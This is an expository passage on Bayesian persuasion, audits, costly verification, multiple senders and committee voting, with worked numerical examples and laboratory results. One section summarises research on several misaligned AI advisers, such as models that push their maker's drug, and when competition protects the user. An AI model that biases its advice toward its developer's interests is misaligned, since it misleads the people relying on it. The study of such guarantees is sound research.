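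x = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)(1 − d)).

He can do so until x reaches 1, which happens when

d = (t − p) / (t(1 − p)).

The cutoff for this maintainer is 0.83, so a tool that catches fewer than 83 percent of flaws changes neither the number of approvals nor the number of false approvals. Above the cutoff, the contributor's test passes everything, and further improvement in the tool benefits the maintainer. If the tool catches 90 percent of flaws, she approves 4 flawed changes and has a net gain of 24.

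The cutoff falls as the prior approaches the threshold: it is 0.37 at a prior of 0.85 and zero at 0.9. An approver who would say yes without evidence therefore benefits from even a weak tool, because the contributor was already giving her no information and cannot make his test easier.

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, find the same pattern with a lie-detecting device. Their sender commits to a rule for saying "good" or "bad" in each state. The device flags a false statement with a fixed probability and never flags a true one. While this probability is low, the sender responds to better detection by lying more often in the bad state, and neither side's payoff changes. Above a cutoff, better detection hurts the sender and helps the receiver.

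Above the cutoff, the sender also begins to lie in good cases by calling them "bad". If the device flags the lie, the receiver knows the case is good and approves. The lies that the device misses make the receiver more willing to accept after an unflagged "bad", including when the case really is bad.

Two changes to the model make detection less useful. If the sender can choose from a larger set of messages, the device doesn't affect either side's payoff, however accurate it is. If the sender's commitment holds only some of the time, a better device can leave the receiver worse off.

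### Random audits

Suppose the maintainer has no tool but can send a random half of the changes to an expert, who always finds out whether a change is sound. She knows which changes the expert has examined.

The contributor's best test stays the same. The test makes no difference for an audited change, because the expert determines whether the change is flawed. For an unaudited change, the maintainer has only the test to go on, so a pass must still make her 90 percent sure that the change is sound. His test again passes one flawed change in six. The expert catches half of these, and this time the contributor cannot make up for it.

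| Maintainer's check | Flawed changes that pass the contributor's test | Approvals per 100 changes | False approvals | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 66.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Tool that catches half of flaws, unexpected | 6.7 | 63.3 | 3.3 | 30 |
| Same tool, expected | 13.3 | 66.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Tool that catches 90 percent of flaws, expected | 40 | 64 | 4 | 24 |
| Expert audit of a random half, expected | 6.7 | 63.3 | 3.3 | 30 |

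Perfect information would be worth 60 to her, since she would approve the 60 sound changes and nothing else. If she audits a share c of the changes, she gains c times 60.

The tool and the audit each catch half of the flawed changes that reach them, but they differ in what the maintainer learns when no flaw turns up. A clean result from the tool makes the change more likely to be sound, which the contributor can use to make up for weaker evidence of his own. The expert picks changes to audit at random, so the maintainer learns nothing about a change from the fact that it wasn't audited.

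The maintainer therefore needs to know whether an audit took place. If the expert worked out of sight and contacted her only when he found a flaw, she could not tell from his silence whether he had found the change sound or had never looked at it. He would then be equivalent to the tool, and her gain would again be zero.

Lie detection, which checks whether a claim is true, can help a receiver more than an audit that reveals the state. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022) studies a sender who cannot commit and a receiver who pays for each inspection and can vary her response by degree. In the receiver's best equilibrium, senders with the best cases make precise, true claims. Those with the worst cases copy these claims, so she inspects such claims at random. Senders in between make a vague claim that she never inspects. Lie detection is better for the receiver here because it gives senders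 with moderate and good cases a reason to be truthful.

### When checking costs money

An approver may benefit from a check she never carries out. Suppose the expert charges the maintainer 0.45 per audit, on the scale where a sound approval is worth 1, and she can decide whether to call him after seeing the test result. An audit saves her 9 whenever it stops a flawed change, so it is worth paying for if she thinks the chance of a flaw is above 5 percent.

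If the contributor kept his old test, a change that passed would still have a 10 percent chance of being flawed. The reviewer would audit every change that passed, and only his 60 sound changes would be approved. He does better with a test that makes her 95 percent sure a change is sound, because she then approves without an audit and he gets 63.2 approvals. Of these, 3.2 are for flawed changes, so she comes out about 32 ahead without paying the expert anything. If the expert's fee were lower, the contributor would have to provide still better evidence.

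Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, attribute a more general version of this result to Matysková and Montes (2023). In the 2023 model, the sender provides information at no cost, and he always has an optimal test after which the receiver doesn't want to learn more. With two states and two actions, a lower cost of checking never hurts the receiver.

Lukyanov and Safaryan show that being able to check can hurt an approver when the sender has to pay for evidence. In their model, each approver can pay to learn the state for certain, and only she knows how much that would cost her. The sender pays more for a test that spreads out the approvers' beliefs more.

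The following example satisfies the conditions of their model. Twenty of every 100 products are good, the threshold is one half, and a wrong decision costs an approver 1. Her cost of checking a product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The firm's best test passes 40 products, half of them good, and costs the firm the value of 15 approvals. Approvers check half of the products that pass. Per 100 products, they make 10 wrong decisions and spend 5 on checking, for a total loss of 15.

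Now suppose the highest possible cost of checking falls from 1 to 0.5. Every approver who sees a pass would check it, so the test would win approval only for the 20 good products. After paying for the test, the firm would have the equivalent of 5 approvals left. Without a test it gets 8, because some approvers check anyway and find 8 good products, so it stops testing. Approvers now check 40 products in 100 instead of 20. They make 12 wrong decisions and spend 4 on checking, for a total loss of 16. The firm loses too, because its approvals fall from 30 to 8.

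Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that for every prior below the threshold, some range of checking costs has this effect, and that it persists when the approvers' thresholds differ slightly. The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of how well informed approvers are. Under other conditions, the sender benefits from cheaper checking even as he provides less evidence, because approvers who would have rejected a product find out for themselves that it is good.

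None of this happens when all approvers have a threshold of one half and the sender's cost of evidence is below a certain level. In that case, lowering the cost of checking never makes his test less informative.

### Approvers with private information

The maintainer's tool never raised a false alarm. Many sources of information can both raise false alarms and miss real problems, and the sender often cannot see what the approver has learned from them.

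*Optimal information disclosure: A linear programming approach* (Kolotilin, 2018) gives the example of a school that chooses a grading policy to get its students hired. Twenty percent of the students are strong, and an employer hires a student who is at least 50 percent likely to be strong. The employer sees the grade and also interviews the student. The interview correctly shows whether the student is strong with a known probability, but the school does not see the result.

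The school can choose a grade that persuades the employer even after a bad interview, or one that persuades only after a good interview. The first has to be much stronger evidence, so the school can give it to far fewer students. The school chooses the first when the interview's accuracy is below about 71 percent, and the second when it is above.

This change can eliminate the employer's gain. When the interview is 70 percent accurate, the school gives a good grade to 28.6 students, including all 20 strong ones, and the employer hires them all. At 75 percent, the school gives a good grade to 80 students, 60 of them weak. The employer hires the 30 who also interview well, and half of them are weak. The table applies Kolotilin's formulas, counting a strong hire as 1 and a weak one as −1.

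| Interview accuracy | Students hired per 100 | Strong students hired | Employer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 70% | 28.6 | 20 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 28.3 | 19.1 | 10 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A 90 percent accurate interview is worth less to the employer than a 70 percent accurate one. Between 71 and 80 percent, more accurate interviews even help the school, because a favorable result is then more convincing. Kolotilin suggests that unreliable interviews may benefit employers by giving schools a reason to provide more informative grades.

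If the school knew the result of a 70 percent accurate interview before grading, it could fit its grading to each student's new prior. The employer would then hire 40 students in 100 and gain nothing, just as without an interview, whereas a private result is worth 11.4 to her. Kolotilin (2015), in *Experimental design to persuade*, finds that when both sides can see the information, greater precision lowers the sender's payoff, so the school gains from better interviews only if the results are private.

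Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, let quality vary by degree. In their example, a shopping platform wants a customer to buy a product whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The customer wants it only if she expects its quality to be at least 0.75. If she has no information of her own, the platform tells her whether quality is above or below 0.5. Products above 0.5 have an average quality of 0.75, so she buys them and on average gains nothing.

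Now suppose that she has some private information that makes her either optimistic or pessimistic, and that optimism is more likely the better the product is. The platform's best plan has three parts:

- It recommends products of middling quality, around 0.75, strongly enough that she buys even if she is pessimistic.
- It gives the very good products and some fairly poor ones the same weaker message, so that she buys only if she is optimistic.
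- It discourages her from buying the worst products.

The very good products don't need a strong recommendation because customers are usually optimistic about them anyway. An optimistic customer now gains from the middling products, since the recommendation has to be good enough for a pessimistic customer.

Guo and Shmaya compare this with drug companies that win approval for one use of a drug and leave doctors to prescribe it for another. Such a company gives up the chance to promote the second use and relies on what doctors already know. Guo and Shmaya cite Bradford, Turner and Williams, who pointed out that a patient treated this way may get the best drug available or an inferior one.

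The platform would not do better by asking the customer how optimistic she is and tailoring its message to her answer. In a related model, Kolotilin, Li and colleagues (*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*) similarly find that a sender can achieve the same results with one public message as with messages that depend on the receiver's report.

### Time to check only one claim

In all these cases the sender decides how much evidence exists. Often, though, the facts already exist and the approver can check only a few of them. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a worker who tells an employer about his performance in two previous jobs. The employer has time to speak to only one of his former employers. The worker knows both ratings, wants to be hired whatever they are, and can say anything he likes.

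Suppose the worker's two ratings are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the employer wants to hire him only if they add up to at least 1. If she ignores what he says, she can do no better than to check one job and hire him if its rating is at least one half, which is the wrong decision 25 percent of the time. If she lets him choose which job she checks and requires a rating of at least two thirds, she is wrong 16.7 percent of the time. A third of these mistakes are rejections of good workers with two middling ratings, such as 0.6 and 0.6. The rest are hires of workers with one high rating and one low one.

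No rule does better, even if it uses random checks. A worker with ratings of 0.6 and 0.6 deserves the job, but workers with ratings of 0.6 and 0.3 or of 0.3 and 0.6 do not. Each undeserving worker can claim two ratings of 0.6, and the employer will catch him only if she checks the rating he is lying about. With one check she cannot catch them both. She must either turn down the deserving worker or hire at least one of the others, so her chances of a mistake with the three workers add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the *L-principle*. They then sort half of all possible workers into such trios, with no worker in more than one. Across that half the chance of a mistake averages at least one third, so every rule is wrong at least 16.7 percent of the time.

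Random checks do help when neither fact means much without the other. Suppose a judge wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but has time to investigate only one of them. Each witness could have given any of ten equally likely accounts. If the suspect's lawyer has to state what both witnesses said and the judge picks one at random to investigate, the judge decides wrongly in 5 percent of cases. Without randomness, the judge decides wrongly in at least 9 percent.

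When there are two facts and the approver can check only one, the best rule needs at most one fair coin toss. Under that rule, the approver is wrong at most a third of the time, whatever the facts and their probabilities.

### Why this approver needs no binding promise

Glazer and Rubinstein first assume that the employer commits to her rule. They then prove that she does not need to, because in some equilibrium she follows the best rule without committing to it.

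In the hiring example, suppose that every worker directs the employer to his better rating. If it is 0.8, the other rating lies between 0 and 0.8, and he deserves the job if it is at least 0.2. The chance of that is 75 percent, so she wants to hire him. If his better rating is two thirds, the chance is exactly 50 percent. Below two thirds it is less than 50 percent, so she wants to turn him down. Her own judgement therefore leads her to the best rule, which is to hire a worker whose better rating is above two thirds.

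The drug regulator, by contrast, gained from a binding standard because the company designed its trial to meet it. The worker cannot change his past ratings, so the employer's rule affects only which one he shows her.

When the evidence is fixed, the best rule never turns down a group of workers who are mostly worth hiring, because the employer would make fewer mistakes by hiring them. But relaxing the rule in the same way for a drug company would lead the company to change its trials.

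*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) credits Glazer and Rubinstein (2008) with finding that the receiver also gains nothing from commitment when the sender presents one piece of his available evidence. Sher (2011) extended this result to decisions with more than two options, under a condition on how the two sides' preferences are related.

### Choosing from a fixed stock of evidence

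Haghtalab and colleagues study a sender who has many true but imprecise pieces of evidence and can show only one. His receiver chooses a number, such as how much to invest, and he wants it to be somewhat higher or lower than she does. If he cannot commit, he picks an extreme item. She knows this and corrects for it, so he does not mislead her on average. But extreme items vary more, which makes her estimate less accurate.

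A sender with more evidence to choose from can therefore be less useful. When extreme pieces of evidence are common enough, the receiver may prefer a sender who shares her preferences but has only one piece over a biased expert who has many. If the expert could commit to a rule for choosing what to show her, he would show the most representative piece, however much their preferences differed.

*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) studies how hard it is to work out the best strategy when the decision is yes or no. Accepting is the right decision in some states and not in others. In each state, the sender has certain items of evidence available and shows exactly one. A job candidate, for instance, may have several degrees and test scores that she can reveal but not forge. The receiver wants to be right as often as possible.

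If neither side can commit, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly, in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Commitment makes the calculation much harder. The results below assume that P does not equal NP, the standard conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly.

- **The receiver commits to a rule for accepting.** No fast method can always come close to her best rule. She might be right nearly twice as often with the best rule as with any that it finds. A factor of two is easy to achieve, because either accepting everyone or rejecting everyone is right at least half the time.
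- **The sender commits to a rule for showing evidence.** No fast method can guarantee him even a fixed fraction of the approvals that he could get. The possible shortfall grows almost in proportion to the number of states.

The sender's problem is harder because he has to decide which items of evidence should lead to acceptance. Each of these items must come with enough good cases to convince the reviewer, and a good case used to support one item can't also support another.

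These results describe the worst cases, and many natural problems are easy to solve. If the sender can prove any true statement about the state, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, both sides can find their best strategies quickly. If he can always stay silent, his own problem becomes easy but the receiver's remains hard. The receiver therefore cannot count on the difficulty of the calculation to protect her.

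Hoefer and colleagues also compare what each side gets with and without commitment. The sender's gain from commitment has no upper limit. For the receiver, the best equilibrium without commitment is as good as commitment, as Glazer and Rubinstein found, but in the worst one she may be right only half as often. A binding rule can still help her if it rules out the bad equilibria.

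## Adding an opposing sender or more approvers

An approver can leave the checking of evidence to someone who wants a rejection, rather than do it herself. In court, for example, the defence can commission its own tests. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, extend their prosecutor example by adding a defence attorney who wants an acquittal whatever the truth is. Both sides can run any test free of charge, and the judge learns every result.

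The defence would run no tests if it acted alone, since the judge acquits by default. The prosecutor would win 60 convictions per 100 defendants if only he could run tests. When both can run tests, the judge learns who is guilty, so she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the other 70.

### Why no doubt survives

With only the prosecutor's best investigation to go on, the judge convicts 60 defendants, half of whom are guilty. Now suppose the defence commissions a test that proves the guilt of one of the 30 guilty defendants and reveals nothing else. Of the other 59, 29 are guilty, so the judge's belief that each is guilty falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and she acquits them all.

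The prosecutor can reply with a test that proves one of the 59 innocent. Half of the remaining 58 are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The defence then proves another defendant guilty, and so on. Each reply settles one more case, and the replies stop only when no case is in doubt.

In the model, the two sides choose their tests at the same time, so this exchange never takes place, but it shows why only full disclosure can be an equilibrium. At any belief of at least 0.5 but below 1, the defence gains from a further test that proves some defendants guilty and leaves the rest just below 0.5. At any belief between 0 and 0.5, the prosecutor gains from a test that clears some defendants and raises the rest to 0.5. Neither side wants another test once the belief is 0 or 1. The same argument works for any prior and any threshold.

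Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version, in which a sender can add to what the others reveal but cannot take anything away. With two or more senders, a set of posteriors that averages to the prior is therefore an equilibrium outcome exactly when no sender would gain from adding information at any of them. One can find the equilibria by checking each sender separately and keeping only the beliefs at which none of them would gain from revealing more.

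Opposition alone does not guarantee this result. The official who funds applications in proportion to her belief gives neither a supporter nor an opponent a reason to run a test. Every outcome is then an equilibrium, including one in which she learns nothing.

### Senders who agree about something

Suppose the second sender is another prosecutor. Neither prosecutor would gain by revealing more when the judge's belief is 0 or at least 0.5, so the original investigation with its 60 convictions is still an equilibrium. Full revelation is also an equilibrium, because neither prosecutor can hide what the other reveals. Gentzkow and Kamenica concede that full revelation is an unappealing prediction when all the senders would rather reveal less. When two equilibria can be ranked by how much they reveal, every sender likes the less informative one at least as much. If the prosecutors settle on the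 equilibrium they prefer, the judge gains nothing from having a second prosecutor.

Opponents can also share an interest. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the judge will convict only if she thinks the CIA probably obtained the confession legally. A terrorist organisation is following the trial to decide how much of its training to devote to resisting torture. Both attorneys want the organisation to remain uncertain about how the CIA obtained the confession.

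If this concern is weak, they still reveal everything, and if it is strong enough, they reveal nothing. At one strength in between, beliefs are stable if they are at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. With a prior of 0.3, the least informative equilibrium leaves the judge with a belief of 0.25 in 90 percent of cases and 0.75 in the other 10 percent. She then reaches the wrong verdict 25 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the 30 percent she would get wrong with no evidence.

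A buyer can learn from rival sellers which product to choose without learning whether to buy at all. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a consumer who can buy from either of two firms or from neither. Either both products are bad, both are good, or only the second is good. She learns for certain whether only the second is good, because the second firm wants her to believe that and the first does not. But she may never learn whether both are good or both are bad, because both firms want her to think they are good.

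### When competition reveals at least as much as collusion

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) compare competing senders with senders who collude. They identify the condition under which competition never produces a less informative outcome than collusion, whatever the senders want. Each sender must be able to bring about any more informative feasible outcome on his own, given what the others reveal. They call such a setting "Blackwell-connected".

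The courtroom meets the condition if each side can run any test, but not if the police hold the only samples or have let them spoil, as in *Arizona v. Youngblood*. If the defence can't run any tests, the prosecutor again gets 60 convictions.

Senders who can test only their own products do not meet the condition either, although competition may still help. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) studies similar senders who each reveal information about their own proposal and compete for one receiver. Each sender reveals more as the number of competitors grows, but reveals everything only in the limit of infinitely many competitors.

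Even where the condition holds, the approver can end up worse off, because two outcomes may reveal different facts, with neither revealing everything the other does. In one example, two senders with identical preferences both want to reveal an important fact and hide a minor one. If each expects the other to reveal the minor fact, neither gains by also revealing the important one. The approver then learns only the minor fact, whereas a single sender would have told her the important one.

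The condition also requires that senders can coordinate their tests, for example by running a follow-up on the cases that the other side's test incriminated. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, instead study senders whose results are independent once the state is fixed. The courtroom result still holds in that setting, because the defence's test can prove the guilt of one in 30 guilty defendants without using the prosecutor's results. Hossain and colleagues cite a more general theorem by Ravindran and Cui, under which senders with exactly opposed interests reveal everything if they have enough messages. The theorem also needs a technical condition, which for an ordinary receiver can hold only if she has a different best action in every state. A yes-or-no approver meets that requirement only when there are just two states.

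Outside such cases, a sender's problem is much harder because he has to design one test for all the beliefs that the other senders' signals might leave the receiver with. This is like persuading many people with different priors at once. Hossain and colleagues prove that finding his best test is NP-hard, even with two senders and even if a close approximation is enough. Finding an equilibrium is also hard in general, at least as hard as the problems in a class called PPAD, which always have a solution but no known fast method for finding it.

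The result about a sender's best test gives a reason to doubt that senders in complicated settings will reach the equilibrium the theory predicts. It relies on large numbers of states and actions, so it does not show that persuading a yes-or-no approver is hard. A fully revealing equilibrium often exists, but it may not be the only one. Hossain and colleagues used neural networks to find approximate local equilibria that the senders prefer to the fully revealing one.

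### Several misaligned AI advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether competition can protect a user who takes advice from several AI models, none of which shares her goals. Each developer fixes its model before release and so commits to how the model will converse. The user knows how the models behave, talks to them and then acts.

The user is well served if her payoff is close to a weighted mix of the advisers' payoffs. Write u(a, y) for her payoff from action a in state y, and U₁ to U_k for those of the k advisers. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that, for every action and state,

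|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Suppose a doctor has to prescribe drug A or drug B. Her payoff is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The maker of each drug offers a model whose payoff equals hers, plus 2 whenever she prescribes that maker's drug. Each model therefore gets a higher payoff when she prescribes its maker's drug, even if that drug is the wrong choice. But the average of the two bonuses is 1 whichever drug she prescribes, so the average of the two models' payoffs is her own payoff plus 1. The condition holds exactly, with weights of one half, c = −1 and ε = 0.

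Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user gets at most 2ε less than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, provided that such an adviser could lead her to her best action. In the example, either maker could switch to a model that reveals the right drug, and the doctor would then prescribe it. In equilibrium neither maker gains from switching, so the average of their payoffs would not rise. That average is the doctor's payoff plus a constant, so she would not gain either, and she must already be choosing the right drug. When the average matches her payoff plus a constant only approximately, the proof uses the match twice, with an error of up to ε each time, which gives the 2ε.

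If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, which is sometimes the right choice, no set of weights cancels out the two models' shared bias toward prescribing something. The smallest possible ε is one half, so the guarantee allows her to lose up to 1, the whole difference between a right and a wrong decision. For the same reason, the condition doesn't protect a yes-or-no approver unless at least one adviser prefers rejection in some cases.

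The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A prosecutor who cares only about convictions and a defence attorney who cares only about acquittals do not meet it, because no mix of their payoffs depends on whether the defendant is guilty, but they still reveal everything.

The advisers also have to take each other into account. In an example from Collina and colleagues, 60 of 90 defendants are guilty, and the two attorneys' payoffs add up exactly to the judge's. If each attorney ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone by default. The defence's test clears the 30 innocent defendants and 30 of the guilty ones. The judge acquits when indifferent, so she frees all 60 defendants it clears. She is right about 60 defendants, the same number as with no evidence, whereas in equilibrium she would be right about all 90. Consulting several models therefore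 doesn't help by itself if their developers design each one as though it were the user's only source.

The guarantee is more robust if the user tries all the models and then relies only on the best one. She then does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser, even if such an adviser could not always lead her to the best action. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) instead studies a single misaligned adviser with no competitors.

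A suitable mix could arise by chance. If every model is built to match the user's goals, and the errors are independent and average out to zero, a large enough group will satisfy the condition. By Collina and colleagues' formula, with two actions and two states, 254 models are enough for a 95 percent chance that ε is at most 0.1. Adding models does not average out a bias they all share, such as a tendency to favour approval.

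Collina and colleagues tested how well such mixes work by giving one language model 100 differently worded prompts. On 1,000 moral scenarios, the best mix had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single version, though the "human" judgements came from the same model with the original prompt. On film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 75 percent. A simple average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version, so the weights mattered. These tests support the idea that a mix can match a person better than any one model does, but they don't show that real developers would reach the equilibrium or that users would draw the right conclusions from the models' output.

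### A second veto

Suppose two judges see the same evidence and must both agree to convict. The prosecutor then has to satisfy the stricter one. If both have a threshold of 0.5, he runs the same investigation as he would for one judge. If the second judge's threshold is 0.9, he has to run the more accurate investigation that she would require on her own.

The judge with the threshold of 0.5 gains a great deal from having a stricter colleague. The regulator in the free-tr ials example needed a binding promise to get the same result, but the colleague doesn't need one because she really is that strict. The strict judge still gains nothing. With a majority vote among three judges, the prosecutor has to satisfy only the one with the middle threshold.

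Two equally strict judges don't necessarily do better when each sees the result of a separate test. Suppose the tests' errors are independent and every guilty defendant fails both. The prosecutor can let each test incriminate 65 percent of innocent defendants, so that both tests incriminate 43 percent of them. One incriminating result makes a judge only 40 percent sure of guilt. But her vote matters only when her colleague also votes to convict, and in those cases the chance of guilt is 50 percent, so she votes to convict. The prosecutor again gets 60 convictions.

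The judges do better if each goes only by her own evidence, as though she were deciding alone. Each test can then incriminate at most 43 percent of innocent defendants, and both tests incriminate only 18 percent. This is a form of receiver commitment, because a judge has to vote to acquit some defendants whom she would convict if she took her colleague's vote into account. The gain also depends on the tests' errors being independent, and it disappears if the prosecutor can show both judges the same result.

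| Judges who must agree | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, threshold 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Two with threshold 0.5, same evidence | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Two with threshold 0.5, separate tests, each allowing for the other's vote | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Two with threshold 0.5, separate tests, each using only her own evidence | 42.9 | 12.9 | 87.1 |
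| Thresholds 0.5 and 0.9, same evidence | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |

### Approvers with different concerns

Approvers often care about different aspects of a proposal, so it can be good for one and bad for another. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, study this case with a sender who needs every member of a group to agree. In their model, whether the proposal is good for one member is correlated with whether it is good for the others.

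Suppose a contractor needs approval from both a safety office with a threshold of 0.9 and a finance office with a threshold of 0.6. Of every 100 projects, 40 are sound on both counts, 40 on neither, 10 only on safety and 10 only on finance. The contractor's safety test passes all 50 safe projects and one in nine of the unsafe ones, and the safety office approves the 55.6 that pass. The finance office receives no evidence from the contractor but still votes to approve every project, because its vote matters only for projects that the safety office has approved. Of those, 74 percent are financially sound, which is above the finance office's threshold.

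Bardhi and Guo call such members "rubber-stampers". When each member's evidence can depend only on her own state, the sender's best plan divides members into rubber-stampers, those who learn their state fully and those who learn it partly. The most demanding members get high-quality information. If each member's evidence can depend on everyone's states, the most demanding members are left indifferent and the more lenient ones gain. In the example, the finance office is better off than if it had decided alone, because the contractor could then have got 83.3 projects past it and left it with no gain. The finance office can sensibly rubber-stamp projects only because the safety office is strict.

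Under majority rule, a sender can exploit such differences to the approvers' disadvantage. Suppose a project will benefit one of three districts, each equally likely, and harm the other two. Each district's representative gains 1 if the project benefits her district and loses 1 if it does not, so without evidence all three vote no. The developer learns which district will benefit and publicly names two districts, the one that will benefit and one of the others chosen at random. The representatives of the named districts each see a 50 percent chance of benefiting and vote yes.

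The project passes every time. Each representative gains 1 in a third of cases and loses 1 in the rest, so all three are worse off than if they had received no evidence, even though the developer never lied. Requiring a unanimous vote would have stopped him, because three representatives cannot each have a 50 percent chance of being the only one to benefit.

Alonso and Câmara's *Persuading Voters* (2016) shows that a politician who designs public evidence can use different results to win over different majorities, and that most voters may be worse off for it. Under some conditions, most voters would therefore prefer to require a larger majority or unanimity, which forces the politician to provide more informative evidence.

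In *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, Wang (2015) compares showing evidence to a committee publicly with showing it to each member privately. Wang finds that the sender never does better with private evidence, but that the members do under some conditions.

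## Laboratory experiments with people as senders and receivers

The theory assumes that approvers update their beliefs correctly and that senders design their tests expecting them to. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying students to play the game. In one of the first such experiments, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (*Rules and Commitment in Communication*, 2022) varied how firmly senders could commit to a test and whether senders could make false statements.

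### An urn with three balls

Each round begins with a random draw from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver guesses the colour of the ball and earns $2 if she is right. The sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Guessing red corresponds to approval, and a red ball corresponds to the good state. The prior probability of a red ball is one third, and the receiver's threshold for guessing red is one half.

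The sender designs a test before he knows the ball's colour, by moving two sliders on a screen. One slider sets how often a red ball produces the message "red" rather than "blue", and the other does the same for a blue ball. The receiver sees both settings and decides what she would guess after each message. By the p/t formula, the sender can get her to guess red at most two thirds of the time. His best test sends "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, so a "red" message leaves her 50 percent sure that the ball is red.

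Seventy New York University students played this version for 25 paid rounds. They kept the same role throughout but changed partners at random, and they saw the outcome after every round. The results below come from the last ten rounds, after the players had had time to learn.

### How receivers responded

In the published supplement to their article, Fréchette and colleagues report that receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time, rather than always, when their posterior was above one half, and 11 percent of the time, rather than never, when it was below. The wording of the message also influenced them. When the posterior was at least one half, they guessed red 62 percent of the time after a "red" message and 38 percent after a "blue" one. Some occasionally guessed blue even when the ball was almost certainly red.

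Most receivers were individually more consistent than they appear in these averages. For each one, Fréchette and colleagues looked for the threshold that best explained her guesses. Of the receivers, 46 percent never departed from such a threshold, and 89 percent followed one in more than four fifths of their guesses. A quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of the one that a rational receiver would have shown in the same rounds. Of the rest, some were sceptical and needed stronger evidence than they should have, while others were gullible and accepted weaker evidence.

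### Why it pays to reveal more

A sender who meets one of these receivers at random does not know her threshold. If he runs the theoretically best test, a "red" message raises her belief in red to exactly 50 percent, which is not enough to persuade the sceptics. A more accurate test produces fewer "red" messages, but they persuade a larger share of receivers. The table illustrates this with invented figures for how receivers respond and leaves out red guesses after a "blue" message.

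| Blue balls that get a "red" message | "Red" messages per 100 rounds | Posterior after "red" | Receivers who then guess red | Red guesses per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 33% | 15% | 15 |
| 50% | 66.7 | 50% | 50% | 33.3 |
| 25% | 50 | 67% | 75% | 37.5 |
| 0% | 33.3 | 100% | 90% | 30 |

In a 2019 version of the article, Fréchette and colleagues estimated the sender's payoff from how receivers actually responded, and the ranking was the same. Revealing nothing was worst, telling the whole truth was better, and hiding part of the truth was best. The best test was slightly more truthful than the theory predicts. In a later treatment that kept the same rules but added an empty message, the best test sends "red" for about 37 percent of blue balls instead of 50 percent.

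The sender's payoff also varies less across tests than it would with rational receivers, which makes it harder for him to find the best test by trial and error.

### How senders behaved

To measure how much a sender revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess that a rational receiver would make after his message. The correlation is 1 if his test always reveals the colour and 0 if the test never gives her a reason to guess red. The theory predicts 0.50, and the average in the experiment was 0.41.

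This average combines very different kinds of sender. Nearly all of them sent "red" for a red ball, but they treated blue balls differently:

| Group | Share of plays | Blue balls reported as "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 29% | 89% |
| Partly informative | 35% | 52% |
| Uninformative | 24% | 10% |
| No clear pattern | 13% | – |

Only about a third of plays resembled the test that is optimal in theory. The average came close to the prediction partly because senders who revealed too much offset those who revealed too little. The median sender stayed in the same group in nine out of ten rounds.

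For a further 72 students, Fréchette and colleagues cut the receiver's reward for correctly guessing red from $2 to 67 cents, which raised her threshold to three quarters. The best test then sends "red" for only one blue ball in six. Senders chose more informative tests, but the change was smaller than the theory predicts. The gap between a rational receiver's average posterior for red balls and for blue balls rose from 0.30 to 0.42, rather than from 0.25 to 0.63. Some senders chose a test that would have worked at the old threshold but was not informative enough for the new one.

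### Secret revisions and false messages

The main experiment had 384 students and six treatments. The sender first announced a test, as before. He then saw the ball and could secretly choose a different message. The computer followed the announced test with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, which both players knew, and otherwise sent the message he had secretly chosen.

In half of the treatments, the sender could send any message. In the other half, his messages were verifiable, so he could send "red" only for a red ball and "blue" only for a blue one, but he could always send the empty message.

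Stronger commitment should give the receiver more information if false messages are possible and less if they are impossible. If false messages are possible, a sender who is free to revise will say "red" about every ball. At 20 percent commitment this makes every message worthless, but at 80 percent he can compensate by announcing a more accurate test. If false messages are impossible, a sender who is free to revise will prove that a red ball is red, so the receiver learns the colour. With full commitment he can avoid this by staying silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones. Silence then has the same effect as a "red" message when false messages are possible, so the two rules should lead to the same result.

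Fréchette and colleagues found that both effects went in the predicted direction, as the table of correlations shows.

| Commitment | Verifiable, predicted | Verifiable, observed | Unverifiable, predicted | Unverifiable, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

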